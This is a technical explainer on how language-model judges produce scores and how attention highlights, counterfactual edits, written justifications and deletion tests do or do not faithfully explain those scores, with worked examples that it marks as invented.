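# Explaining the scores of language model judges: attention highlights, counterfactual edits, written justifications and tests of their faithfulness

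## How a language model judge reaches a score, and what it means to explain it

A language model judge is a language model used to grade a text or to choose between texts, often ones written by other language models. Developers use judges to rank models on public leaderboards and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also listed explainability as an advantage of the method, since a judge can write out its reasons next to the score.

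That advantage depends on how the stated reasons relate to the score. If a judge gives a summary 3 out of 5 and writes "the summary gets a date wrong", that sentence can be true even if the wrong date isn't why the score was 3. The same doubt applies to the two main alternatives, highlights and counterfactual edits. A highlight marks the input words that supposedly mattered most, and a counterfactual edit changes one property of the text to see whether the score changes. Resolving the doubt requires some knowledge of how the judge produces the score.

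### What a judge outputs

In single-text rating, the judge gets a prompt with a task, grading criteria and one text, and returns a number on a scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise choice, it gets two texts and picks the better one, usually with a tie allowed. Pairwise choice can pick up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which matters a good deal for mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials with their default prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

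A reward model also scores responses, but it outputs only a number, with no written reason. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that produces one number. They then train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Training usually aims to increase σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward for the response people preferred, r₂ is the reward for the one they rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because this objective depends only on the difference between rewards, adding 10 to every reward would not change it. A reward of 2.1 can therefore be explained only by comparing the response with another one.

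A judge that rates or chooses in words does so by predicting tokens. At the position where the rating belongs, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "1", "2" and so on. The simplest way to get a score is to let the model write one token. How it picks that token depends on a setting called temperature. At 0 it picks the most likely token, and at 1 it draws one at random according to the probabilities.

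An evaluator who can see the probabilities can do better by computing the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) credits this idea to Liu and colleagues, whose 2023 method is called G-Eval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure as starting with the judge writing a list of evaluation steps. The evaluator then exponentiates the log-probability of each rating, divides by the total over all five ratings so that the results sum to one, and computes the weighted average. For pairwise choice, the corresponding quantity is log p(A) − log p(B), the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer tokens. It is positive when A is more probable and zero when both are equally probable.

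Suppose a judge rates a news summary from 1 to 5, and the summary gives a wrong date. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The judge puts probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05 on the ratings 1 to 5, so the expected rating is

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.38.

An editor corrects the date and touches nothing else. The probabilities become 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.20, and the expected rating becomes

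1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.89,

a rise of 0.51. If the editor instead leaves the wrong date in place and removes a neutral sentence, the expected rating is 3.34, a fall of 0.04.

The most likely rating is a much cruder measure than the expected rating. For the original summary it is 3, which doesn't show that 4 was almost as likely. Correcting the date raises it a whole point, to 4. But a trivial edit that moved 0.03 of probability from 3 to 4 would do the same, because 4 would then lead by 0.43 to 0.42, while the expected rating would rise by only 0.03. The most likely rating can also miss a small change entirely. If 0.04 of probability moves from 4 to 3, the expected rating falls by 0.04, but the most likely rating stays at 3.

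This lost information can help a judge agree with people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared averaging over the judge's probabilities with taking its most likely answer, using pairs of responses for which human annotators had marked the better one. Averaging did better in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated responses singly on a 9-point scale without writing reasons, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark. On those tied pairs, the averaged ratings reached 72% accuracy.

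Some judges concentrate so much probability on one rating that averaging over the possible ratings adds little. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes a model that put nearly 100% of its probability on one answer, and flattens the distribution with a temperature of 10 before averaging. This recovers a usable signal, but the result no longer reflects how often the judge would actually write each rating.

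### Reasons before the score, or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. When a judge writes the score first, it computes the score in one pass over the prompt, so any reasons it writes afterwards can't have caused the score. Those reasons may still correctly describe what caused it.

When the judge writes its reasons before the score, they become part of the input to the score. The computation that produces the score then includes generating every token of the reasons, as well as the final pass over the prompt and reasons together. The probability of rating s for prompt x is P(s | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(s | x, r), where the sum is over all the reasons r that the judge might write. An evaluator who reads the rating's token probabilities after one written justification sees only P(s | x, r) for that justification.

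Wang and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's single-text ratings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of the probabilities. The average standard deviation was 0.103 when the model gave no reasons and 0.039 when it gave reasons first. They interpret this as the model settling on one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. If so, a narrow distribution after a justification is weak evidence that the judge would return the same rating on a fresh run, since a different justification might lead to a different rating.

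Writing reasons first does not reliably improve the score either. When Wang and colleagues used expected ratings, accuracy was higher without reasons in 30 of 40 cases. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write a critique before the verdict, judges that write one after it, and judges that write only a verdict. Judges that wrote the critique after the verdict had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and verdict-only judges were the most repeatable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict, which is plausible, but their comparison does not directly establish it.

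Reasoning models complicate the distinction because they generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. In a pilot study, Ayyagari (2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*) could not switch off this reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and set it to 128 tokens, the minimum the model accepts. Telling such a model to give the score first affects only its visible output. The hidden reasoning still comes before the score and is part of the computation, even if only the vendor can read it.

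### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. For a judge, a faithful explanation identifies what actually determined the score. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of both whether the model is right and whether the explanation is faithful.

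Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human raters cannot test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also rejected testing faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanation. Their counterexample is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

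Readers are strongly tempted to rely on plausibility when a judge explains its score, because they can often check the reason it gives. Anyone who opens the source article can confirm that the summary's date is wrong, but neither this check nor the justification shows that the date lowered the score. The evidence for that is the score's rise from 3.38 to 3.89 after the date was corrected. A critique can also match a verdict without having influenced it. Zhang and colleagues had a second model check whether each critique supported its verdict, and in seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict, which could not have influenced it, passed more often than critiques written before it.

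If human opinion is out, something else has to stand in for direct knowledge of the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on one of three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. An explanation method then fails if it explains two identically behaving models differently.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations of near-identical cases should agree.
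- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This licenses the common test of erasing the highlighted words to see whether the output changes.

They endorsed none of these outright, and the independence assumed in the last one is doubtful for ordinary prose, where the effect of a "not" depends on the word after it. They also thought it unproductive to ask simply whether a method is faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so some input will always show where it is unfaithful. It is more useful to ask how faithful the method is, for which model and on which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach through proxies, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

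### Three kinds of explanation and the access each needs

| Explanation | Question it answers | Least access needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight from attention weights | Which input words did the model draw on while computing the score? | Model weights |
| Counterfactual edit | Which change to the text would move the score? | Text only, with repeated runs; token probabilities show smaller shifts |
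| Written justification | What reasons does the judge give? | Text only |

An attention weight is the share that one of the model's attention heads gives to an earlier token when it updates the current one. Vendors of hosted models do not normally expose these values, but highlights can also be made in other ways. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbation methods, which score a word by how far the probability of the output drops when the word is masked or altered. These methods need only token probabilities, but they take one run per word, so a 300-word summary needs 300 runs. Gradient methods estimate the same sensitivity with one forward and one backward pass for a single rating token, but they need access to the model's parameters.

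A judge can also write any of these explanations itself. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a purchase from the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful." When asked to explain its prediction, the model can reason step by step, list "expensive" and "high quality" as the important words, or state that a review calling the product "not very useful" would have reversed the prediction. The list of words is a written justification in the form of a highlight, not a measurement, and the claim about the altered review is untested until someone runs the model on that review.

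Hosted judges usually return only text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language model judges returned a verdict and an explanation but no probability, and one of them, a cheaper model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, ran at an enforced temperature of 1.0. An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by sampling the judge repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) did this with 20 runs at temperature 1, and *One Prompt To Rule Them All* used about 100 runs.

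Whether that is enough depends on the size of the effect. In the summary example, the judge's ratings sampled at temperature 1 have a standard deviation of 0.78. If each version were rated once, the corrected summary would score higher 51% of the time, the same 32% and lower 16%. With 100 samples of each version, the standard error on the difference is about 0.11, which is small enough to detect the date's effect of 0.51 but far too large to detect the neutral sentence's effect of 0.04. Reducing the standard error to half of 0.04 would take roughly 3,000 samples per version.

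Some interfaces return probabilities for only a few tokens at each position. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a procedure for an interface that returns the top five. It finds the position where the score appears, keeps the alternatives that are valid scores, gives any missing score a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Stray formatting tokens can take some of the five places. If one displaced rating 1 in the summary example, the expected rating would be 3.36 / 0.98 = 3.43 instead of 3.38, an error larger than the effect of the neutral sentence.

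Researchers with access to a judge's weights can examine its internal values to investigate questions that they couldn't answer from any single output. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), for example, trained a linear classifier on values recorded just before a pairwise verdict to predict whether swapping the two answers would change which one the judge preferred.

### Which score, and how steady it is

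An explanation has to specify the output it explains. Wu and colleagues do this by defining the importance of each input word as a function of the input, the model and one particular output. An explanation of a rating also has to compare it with another rating, because "Why 3?" might mean "why 3 and not 4?" or "why 3 and not 2?", and the answers can differ.

In the summary example, the log-probability of 3 exceeds that of 4 by ln(0.45 / 0.40) = 0.12 when the date is wrong. Correcting the date changes this difference to ln(0.20 / 0.55) = −1.01, a shift of 1.13 towards 4. The lead of 3 over 2 barely changes, from ln(0.45 / 0.08) = 1.73 to ln(0.20 / 0.04) = 1.61. The wrong date is therefore a good explanation of why the summary got a 3 rather than a 4, but it explains almost nothing about why the summary got a 3 rather than a 2.

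A score also has to be repeatable before anyone can explain it. A judge at temperature 0 should return the same verdict every time, but hosted judges often don't. Ayyagari gave four judges identical inputs ten times on one cloud platform, with the model version fixed, and measured how often two runs disagreed about the same comparison. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the disagreement rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.71% on another benchmark.

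These averages combine two very different groups of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on the rest any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Averaging over many comparisons mostly removes this inconsistency from a leaderboard, and the top five models in Gemini's ranking were the same in all ten runs. Averaging over comparisons doesn't help when explaining a single verdict, and people probably most want explanations for close calls.

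Newer and larger judges also differ in how consistently they repeat their scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 cases from a Thai bar exam at temperature 0 with three random seeds. The scores from Claude 4.6 Opus had an average standard deviation of 0.00, those from Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.25 and those from GPT-5.4 Pro 0.39. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were identical over three runs.

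Raising the temperature makes verdicts less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times per question at temperature 1 and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. This figure is close to Ayyagari's, but the two measure different things. If 43 of 50 runs choose one answer, Yagubyan's rate is 14%, while the share of disagreeing pairs of runs is nearly 25%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs and picked answers of similar quality, so the 13.6% includes order effects and comes from hard cases.

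In those hard cases, the judges kept naming winners even though the ratings they gave the two answers separately differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Asking a judge to explain why A won may therefore presuppose a difference that hardly appears in its separate ratings.

Repeatability does not show that a score is correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found essay-scoring judges that were highly consistent with themselves but whose scores were still off, each in its own direction. Reliability statistics borrowed from classical test theory can also mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a coefficient of 0.52 that an error-free scorer would also have received on the same responses. Rerunning the judge on the item in question gives a result that is easier to interpret.

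Swapping the order of two answers often changes more of a judge's verdicts than rerunning the same comparison. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of image edits, reports that one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after an identical repeat. A judge can also be consistent across reruns but sensitive to order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's tests, where the reference answer always came first. On pairs of summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Haiku did not pick the same summary after a swap, and in 794 of them it chose the second position both times. Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that its measure of conflicting verdicts on the same pair stayed between 0.405 and 0.415 for one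 Qwen3 model on difficult items, whatever the temperature.

The order of the criteria in the prompt can also affect the score when a judge rates a single text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order changed the top-ranked response in 21–38% of cases even for the least biased judge. The requested output format affects scores too, so an explanation applies only to the exact prompt used.

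When a judge compares two answers, Zheng and colleagues recommended calling it twice with the answers swapped and declaring a winner only if both calls agree. Wang and colleagues average the two results instead. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the influence of the text from that of position. It codes verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the answer shown first, and treats each verdict as the sum of a preference q for the text and a bias b for the first position. The first order gives q + b and the swapped order gives −q + b, so q is half the difference between the two verdicts and b is half their sum. A verdict of +2 followed by a tie yields q = 1 and b = 1, which means that half of the original margin came from position. The method assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal in size, and it can distort results near the ends of the scale.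 But when both orders return +1, q is zero and the whole verdict comes from position. An explanation that highlights words in the winning text or praises its clarity would then be unfaithful, even if it seemed plausible.

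## Attention highlights: how they are computed and how they are tested

A language model contains many attention heads, spread over its layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a head updates a token, it computes a query vector q for that token and a key vector k for every token up to that point. Its attention weight on token j is

α_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d),

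where d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights always sum to one. If q · k / √d is 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, for example, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head also computes a value vector v for each token and passes on the weighted sum Σ_j α_j v_j.

An attention highlight shades each word of the input by the attention weight it received while the judge was producing its score. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of these weights at every token, so whoever makes the highlight must choose which sets to use and how to combine them.

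### From attention weights to a highlight

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, give a complete recipe for a pairwise judge, although they designed it for training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and normally treats all tokens in a response as equally important. Huang and colleagues have the model judge each pair first, and then give more weight in training to the tokens it attended to. Their procedure is:

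1. Ask the judge to answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and take the attention weights from that verdict token to every token of both responses.
2. Use only the last layer, and average over its heads.
3. Swap the two responses, repeat, and average each token's two weights.
4. Divide each weight by the total for its response, so that the weights within a response sum to one.
5. In any response of at least five tokens, reset the first token's weight to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and rescale the others so that the total is still one.

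To show the result to a reader, an evaluator has to merge tokens into words by adding up their weights. For sentences, it is better to average the token weights, because otherwise the longest sentence will usually look the most important.

The summary with the wrong date can serve as an example. The judge rates it alone, so no swap is needed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the summary has 120 tokens, three of them in the date. The judge gives 30% of its attention to the summary and the rest to the instructions and the source article. The date gets 0.9% of the total and the summary's first token gets 3.6%. Dividing by 0.30 converts these to 3% and 12% of the attention on the summary. Resetting the first token's share to 1/120 and rescaling the rest raises the date's share to 3.4%. If the judge attended equally to every token in the summary, the date would get 2.5%, so it received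 about 1.35 times its even share.

A language model predicts each token from the position just before it, so the attention weights that fed into a one-token verdict are the ones at the last token of the prompt. The weights at the verdict's own position help to predict the next token. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages of a long prompt that led to a given output by appending the output to the prompt and averaging the weights at all the output tokens. This is reasonable for a long answer, but for a one-token verdict it would use only weights that the model computed after the verdict. If a judge writes reasons before its score, a highlight drawn only from the weights used to predict the score also leaves out any influence the prompt had through those reasons.

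Researchers also differ on which heads to use. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, average over every head in every layer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, test two ways of picking a single head. One takes the head in the last layer that contributes most to the answer. The other, MechLight, searches all layers for the head that most raises the probability of the model's answer relative to a specific alternative. For a pairwise judge whose verdict is A, this would be the head that adds most to log p(A) − log p(B).

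Averaging attention weights over both orders of the responses only makes sense if the judge prefers the same response both times. If the verdict flips, the average mixes weights from two opposite verdicts, so it doesn't explain either one.

The training results suggest that these weights contain some useful information. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, compared with 49.0% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard their method was slightly worse, at 52.1% against 54.0%. They tried five of the model's 32 layers, and the last one worked best.

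But better training is weak evidence that attention weights explain the verdict, because token weights from a different source were about as useful. Huang and colleagues also had the model write importance scores from 1 to 5 for parts of each response and trained on those instead. Training on the written scores gave a better result on Arena-Hard (61.4%) and a slightly worse one on AlpacaEval (58.0%), with about a sixth as many training examples but more passes over them. Huang and colleagues also say they do not assume attention is interpretable.

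In their list of the most heavily weighted tokens for one model, seven of the top ten were words like "True", "No" and "Negative". Step 4 might produce this list by itself, even if the judge doesn't look for the part of a response that states an answer. If a response consists only of the word "True", that word gets a weight of 1, whereas a token in a response of average length (269 tokens) gets about 0.004. Multiplying each weight by the length of its response before averaging would show how much of the pattern remains after correcting for length.

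### Attention and self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to investigate self-preference, a known bias in which a judge favours its own responses. It measures this bias as the difference between how often a judge picks its own responses and how often a panel of three other models picks them. The panel helps separate bias from quality, since a good model's responses may be better. In a comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was 25.6 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 0.2 with the instruction-tuned version.

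Chen and colleagues then averaged each judge's attention in each layer over all the tokens of a response and over all test cases. Both judges attended more to the Instruct model's responses, which the researchers attributed to those responses' higher quality. Each judge also attended more to its own responses than the other judge did. Chen and colleagues concluded that this extra attention contributes to self-preference.

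The second pattern suggests that something about the match between judge and text matters, because a judge that simply attended more to responses in general would give more attention to both kinds. But this doesn't show that the attention causes the bias. A judge might attend more to text that resembles its own output and separately rate that text higher. Or the preference might already form in an early layer, and later layers might attend more to the response as a result.

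The bias figures also fit the causal explanation poorly, because both judges attended more to their own responses but only one had a substantial bias. This isn't decisive, since the extra attention might have been larger in the biased judge or might have affected it more. Changing the attention, for example by switching off single heads, would test whether it affects the preference, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

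Their explanation for the first pattern is that better responses attract more attention, but differences in response length could explain it more simply. If a response gets 20% of a judge's attention, the average per token is 0.2% for a 100-token response and 0.1% for a 200-token one. Chen and colleagues capped the length of responses, which reduces this problem but does not make the lengths equal.

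### Why a large weight can have little effect

Some tokens, usually called attention sinks, attract attention regardless of the text's content. The first token of a text is often one. In Huang and colleagues' data, the first token of a response received 12.55% of the response's attention in one model and 8.25% in the other, while the second token received 3.35% and 2.11%. Step 5 resets the weight of these first tokens because they mostly belonged to stock opening phrases. Without this correction, three of four benchmark scores fell slightly and the fourth rose slightly.

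*AttnTrace* reports another kind of sink, in which attention within a passage gathers on a few tokens such as full stops. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the whole sentence. They therefore keep the sinks, and score each passage by averaging the attention on the few tokens that receive the most. If they are right, a highlight on a full stop could be a sign that the sentence mattered, but a reader looking at individual words would probably dismiss it as noise.

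By the time the last layer reads a token, earlier layers have mixed in information from the tokens before it. If the source article comes before the summary in the prompt and their dates conflict, the model could store information about the conflict at the summary's date, at the next full stop, or in several places. In a pairwise prompt, tokens in the second answer can take in information from the first, but not the other way round. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found evidence of this mixing in smaller models, where attention matched the importance of the intermediate representations better than the importance of the input words at the same positions.

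Repetition also lowers the weight of any single token, because attention spreads over all the passages that push the model towards the same output. If m tokens have identical key vectors, the formula gives them identical weights, so none can get more than 1/m. A summary that repeats the wrong date four times could therefore have no strongly highlighted date, even if the error decided the score. *AttnTrace* confirmed the effect by adding more and more passages that supported the same false answer while keeping the prompt length constant. The largest weight on any of them fell steadily. Its remedy is to run the model many times on random subsets of the passages and average the results. This works when the input is a collection of separate documents, but removing random sentences from a summary would change the summary being rated.

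Even without sinks, mixing or repetition, a token's contribution to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Token j contributes α_j v_j, so a token with a weight of 0.6 adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Later layers can then cancel the head's contribution, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge for their method.

Finally, attention weights are never negative, so a highlight on the date can't show whether the date raised or lowered the score. That is a serious omission for someone who wants to know why a summary got only 3 out of 5.

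### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) started a long argument about whether attention weights explain anything with their paper *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied small recurrent networks (an older type of language model) with one attention layer. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in output when the word is left out. Attention correlated only weakly with either measure, although the two agreed well with each other.

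Their other experiment changed the weights directly. For each input, they kept the rest of the trained network fixed and shuffled the attention weights, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same. For many inputs they found very different weights that gave essentially the same output. They argued that if highlights on quite different words go with the same prediction, there is no reason to treat the original highlight as the explanation.

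Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this treats each weight as if it could be chosen freely. A trained network computes its weights from its parameters and might never produce the ones the search found. They instead trained a second model to match the first model's predictions on every input while making its attention as different as possible, so that the alternative weights would at least come from a working model.

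This test has its own weaknesses. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that the second model has to copy even the first model's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. When its attention does differ, the test can't show whether the difference reflects another legitimate reason for the prediction or an artificial one.

Later experiments made the original result look less general. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* obtained very different attention weights both by training an entirely new model, which worked well, and by starting from an existing model and keeping its parameters frozen, which caused a large drop in accuracy. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the method for classification but could not get it to produce different weights for question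 answering or for inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

The dispute was not settled, and Huang and colleagues still described the question as open in 2026. It did establish that a highlight's faithfulness has to be tested, and that the result may not carry over to another task. The early experiments also provide little evidence about current judges, because the weights in a network with one attention layer act close to the output, whereas a judge with 32 layers can use and rework the same information many times.

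### Gradients and ablation

Jain and Wallace's two comparison measures can also produce highlights. Sun and colleagues measure the effect of leaving out a word (ablation) by replacing it with a padding token, which carries no content, and recording how far the answer's logit falls. The logit is the raw score from which the model computes the answer's probability. Integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, starts from an input made entirely of padding, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. Sun and colleagues use 10 steps.

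For a judge, the output can be the expected rating or log p(A) − log p(B). Both methods then give signed results, so they can show that a word lowered the score. Both also require more computation than attention, which needs one pass through the model, or two with a swap. These integrated gradients take 10 forward and backward passes.

It is unclear whether the extra computation produces a better explanation. In Sun and colleagues' tests, ablation was the best of the three established methods, though its results varied a lot between models and datasets, and integrated gradients did about as badly as attention. Basu and Chakraborty, who used a simpler gradient method, found attention more faithful than gradients on short texts and about equally faithful on long ones. They did not include ablation, but their test would have favoured it because the test removes words, and ablation picks its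 highlights in nearly the same way.

### The deletion test

The usual test of a highlight, erasing words to see whether the output changes, has two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the highlighted words are gone:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

where x is the input, r is the set of highlighted words and f is normally the probability of the model's original answer. A high value suggests that the answer depended on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain:

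sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

Here a low value is good, because it means the highlighted words are enough to produce the answer.

Neither number means much without a comparison, since removing any words at all may change the output. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each highlight with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. Their example is a model that gives a probability of 0.78 that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words left, the probability is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The share of the signal that survives is

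(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the highlight has a win rate of 92%. A win rate of 50% would mean the highlight is no better than chance.

Comparing with random sets makes a large difference. Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to steps of written reasoning, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. Raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random steps gave different verdicts in 44% of them, and in 92% of these disagreements only the raw score was favourable. For one Llama model on a sentiment task, raw comprehensiveness was a seemingly excellent 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%.

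A high average win rate can still leave an individual explanation uncertain. Basu and Chakraborty compute a p-value by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well as the highlight, then dividing by 51. For the film review that is 5 / 51 = 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 despite the 92% win rate. In their tests on BERT, an older and smaller model, attention highlights were significantly better than random for none of 500 short film reviews and for 33% of 500 long ones. Someone defending the highlight for one particular score should compare it with more than 50 random sets and report the result for that score.

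### How the words are removed

Deleting words leaves broken text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because a particular word is gone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes this as a major concern with tests that alter a model's inputs without retraining it.

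Basu and Chakraborty repeated their test with another way of removing words to see how much the method matters. They replaced the words outside the highlight with random tokens from other examples, rather than deleting them, and filtered out tokens that would give away the answer. The film review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The surviving signal falls from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92% to 68%, although the highlight is the same.

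They ran both versions on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, keeping the top 20% of tokens each time. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on an inference task, where attention highlights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but did worse than random with replacement, at 42.6%.

That gap of 44 percentage points is exceptional. On short texts, the median gap in favour of deletion was only 1.7 points. If any win rate above 55% counts as positive evidence, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen's highlights on the same inference task scored 77.3% and 77.5% under the two methods, and this agreement is much better evidence than either score alone. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long text leaves the model with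 very little text.

With GPT-2 on short reviews, replacing words with a placeholder token instead of deleting them lowered the win rate from 59.8% to 12.9%. Changing the wording of the prompt lowered it from 72.7% to 43.4%. A highlight that tests as faithful under one prompt may therefore not be faithful under another.

With deletion, highlights did worse than random (a win rate below 50%) in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and highlighting method. Only 4 of these 18 used attention. The rest used gradients, which often picked out function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty also compared highlights with the words that people had marked as important, and detected no correlation between agreement with people and win rate. Their sample could have missed a weak correlation, but the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human opinion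 to test faithfulness.

### Deleting words from a text that a judge is grading

All of these tests used tasks in which the answer can stay the same when the text is damaged. For example, "gorgeous seductive" is not a sentence, but it is still clearly positive. A judge of writing quality, however, is supposed to lower its score for broken grammar and missing information.

Suppose the summary says "The council approved the budget on 12 March", and the highlight marks "12 March", which is the wrong date. Deleting those two words should raise the score by removing the error, but it should also lower the score because the sentence now omits a fact and ends in "on". Suppose the expected rating falls from 3.38 to 3.32. An evaluator then deletes 50 random sets of two words. The rating falls by 0.18 on average, and 45 of the sets cause a larger fall than the highlight did. (These numbers are also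 invented.) The highlight therefore has a win rate of 10% and fails badly by the usual standard. Yet correcting the date raised the rating by 0.51, which shows that the date mattered.

The test goes wrong partly because it looks for a fall in the score. To explain a low score, the evaluator should look for words whose removal raises the score, or lowers it less than random deletions do. In the example, deleting the highlighted words lowered the score by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the random sets. The difference of 0.12 has the right sign, but it is less than a quarter of the effect of correcting the date. It is also meaningful only if deleting the date does about as much damage as deleting two other words. Random sets made up of similar words, such as other dates and names in the summary, would make that assumption more reasonable.

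Using the probability of the original rating as f avoids the problem of sign, but it doesn't show whether an edit raised or lowered the rating. Correcting the date reduces the probability of a 3 from 0.45 to 0.20, so the date rightly looks important. An edit that made the summary worse and moved the judge towards 2 could reduce it by the same amount. The expected rating distinguishes the two cases because it rises in the first and falls in the second.

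Sufficiency is even less suitable. If an evaluator keeps only the highlighted fifth of a summary, the judge will probably rate it close to 1, whichever words are left. Suppose the judge gives an empty summary an expected rating of 1.10 and the highlighted fragments 1.15. The surviving signal is (1.15 − 1.10) / (3.38 − 1.10) = 0.02. Random fragments would score about the same, so chance would largely decide the win rate. Replacing the missing words with random ones doesn't improve the text, so agreement between the two versions of the test is much weaker evidence here than for classification.

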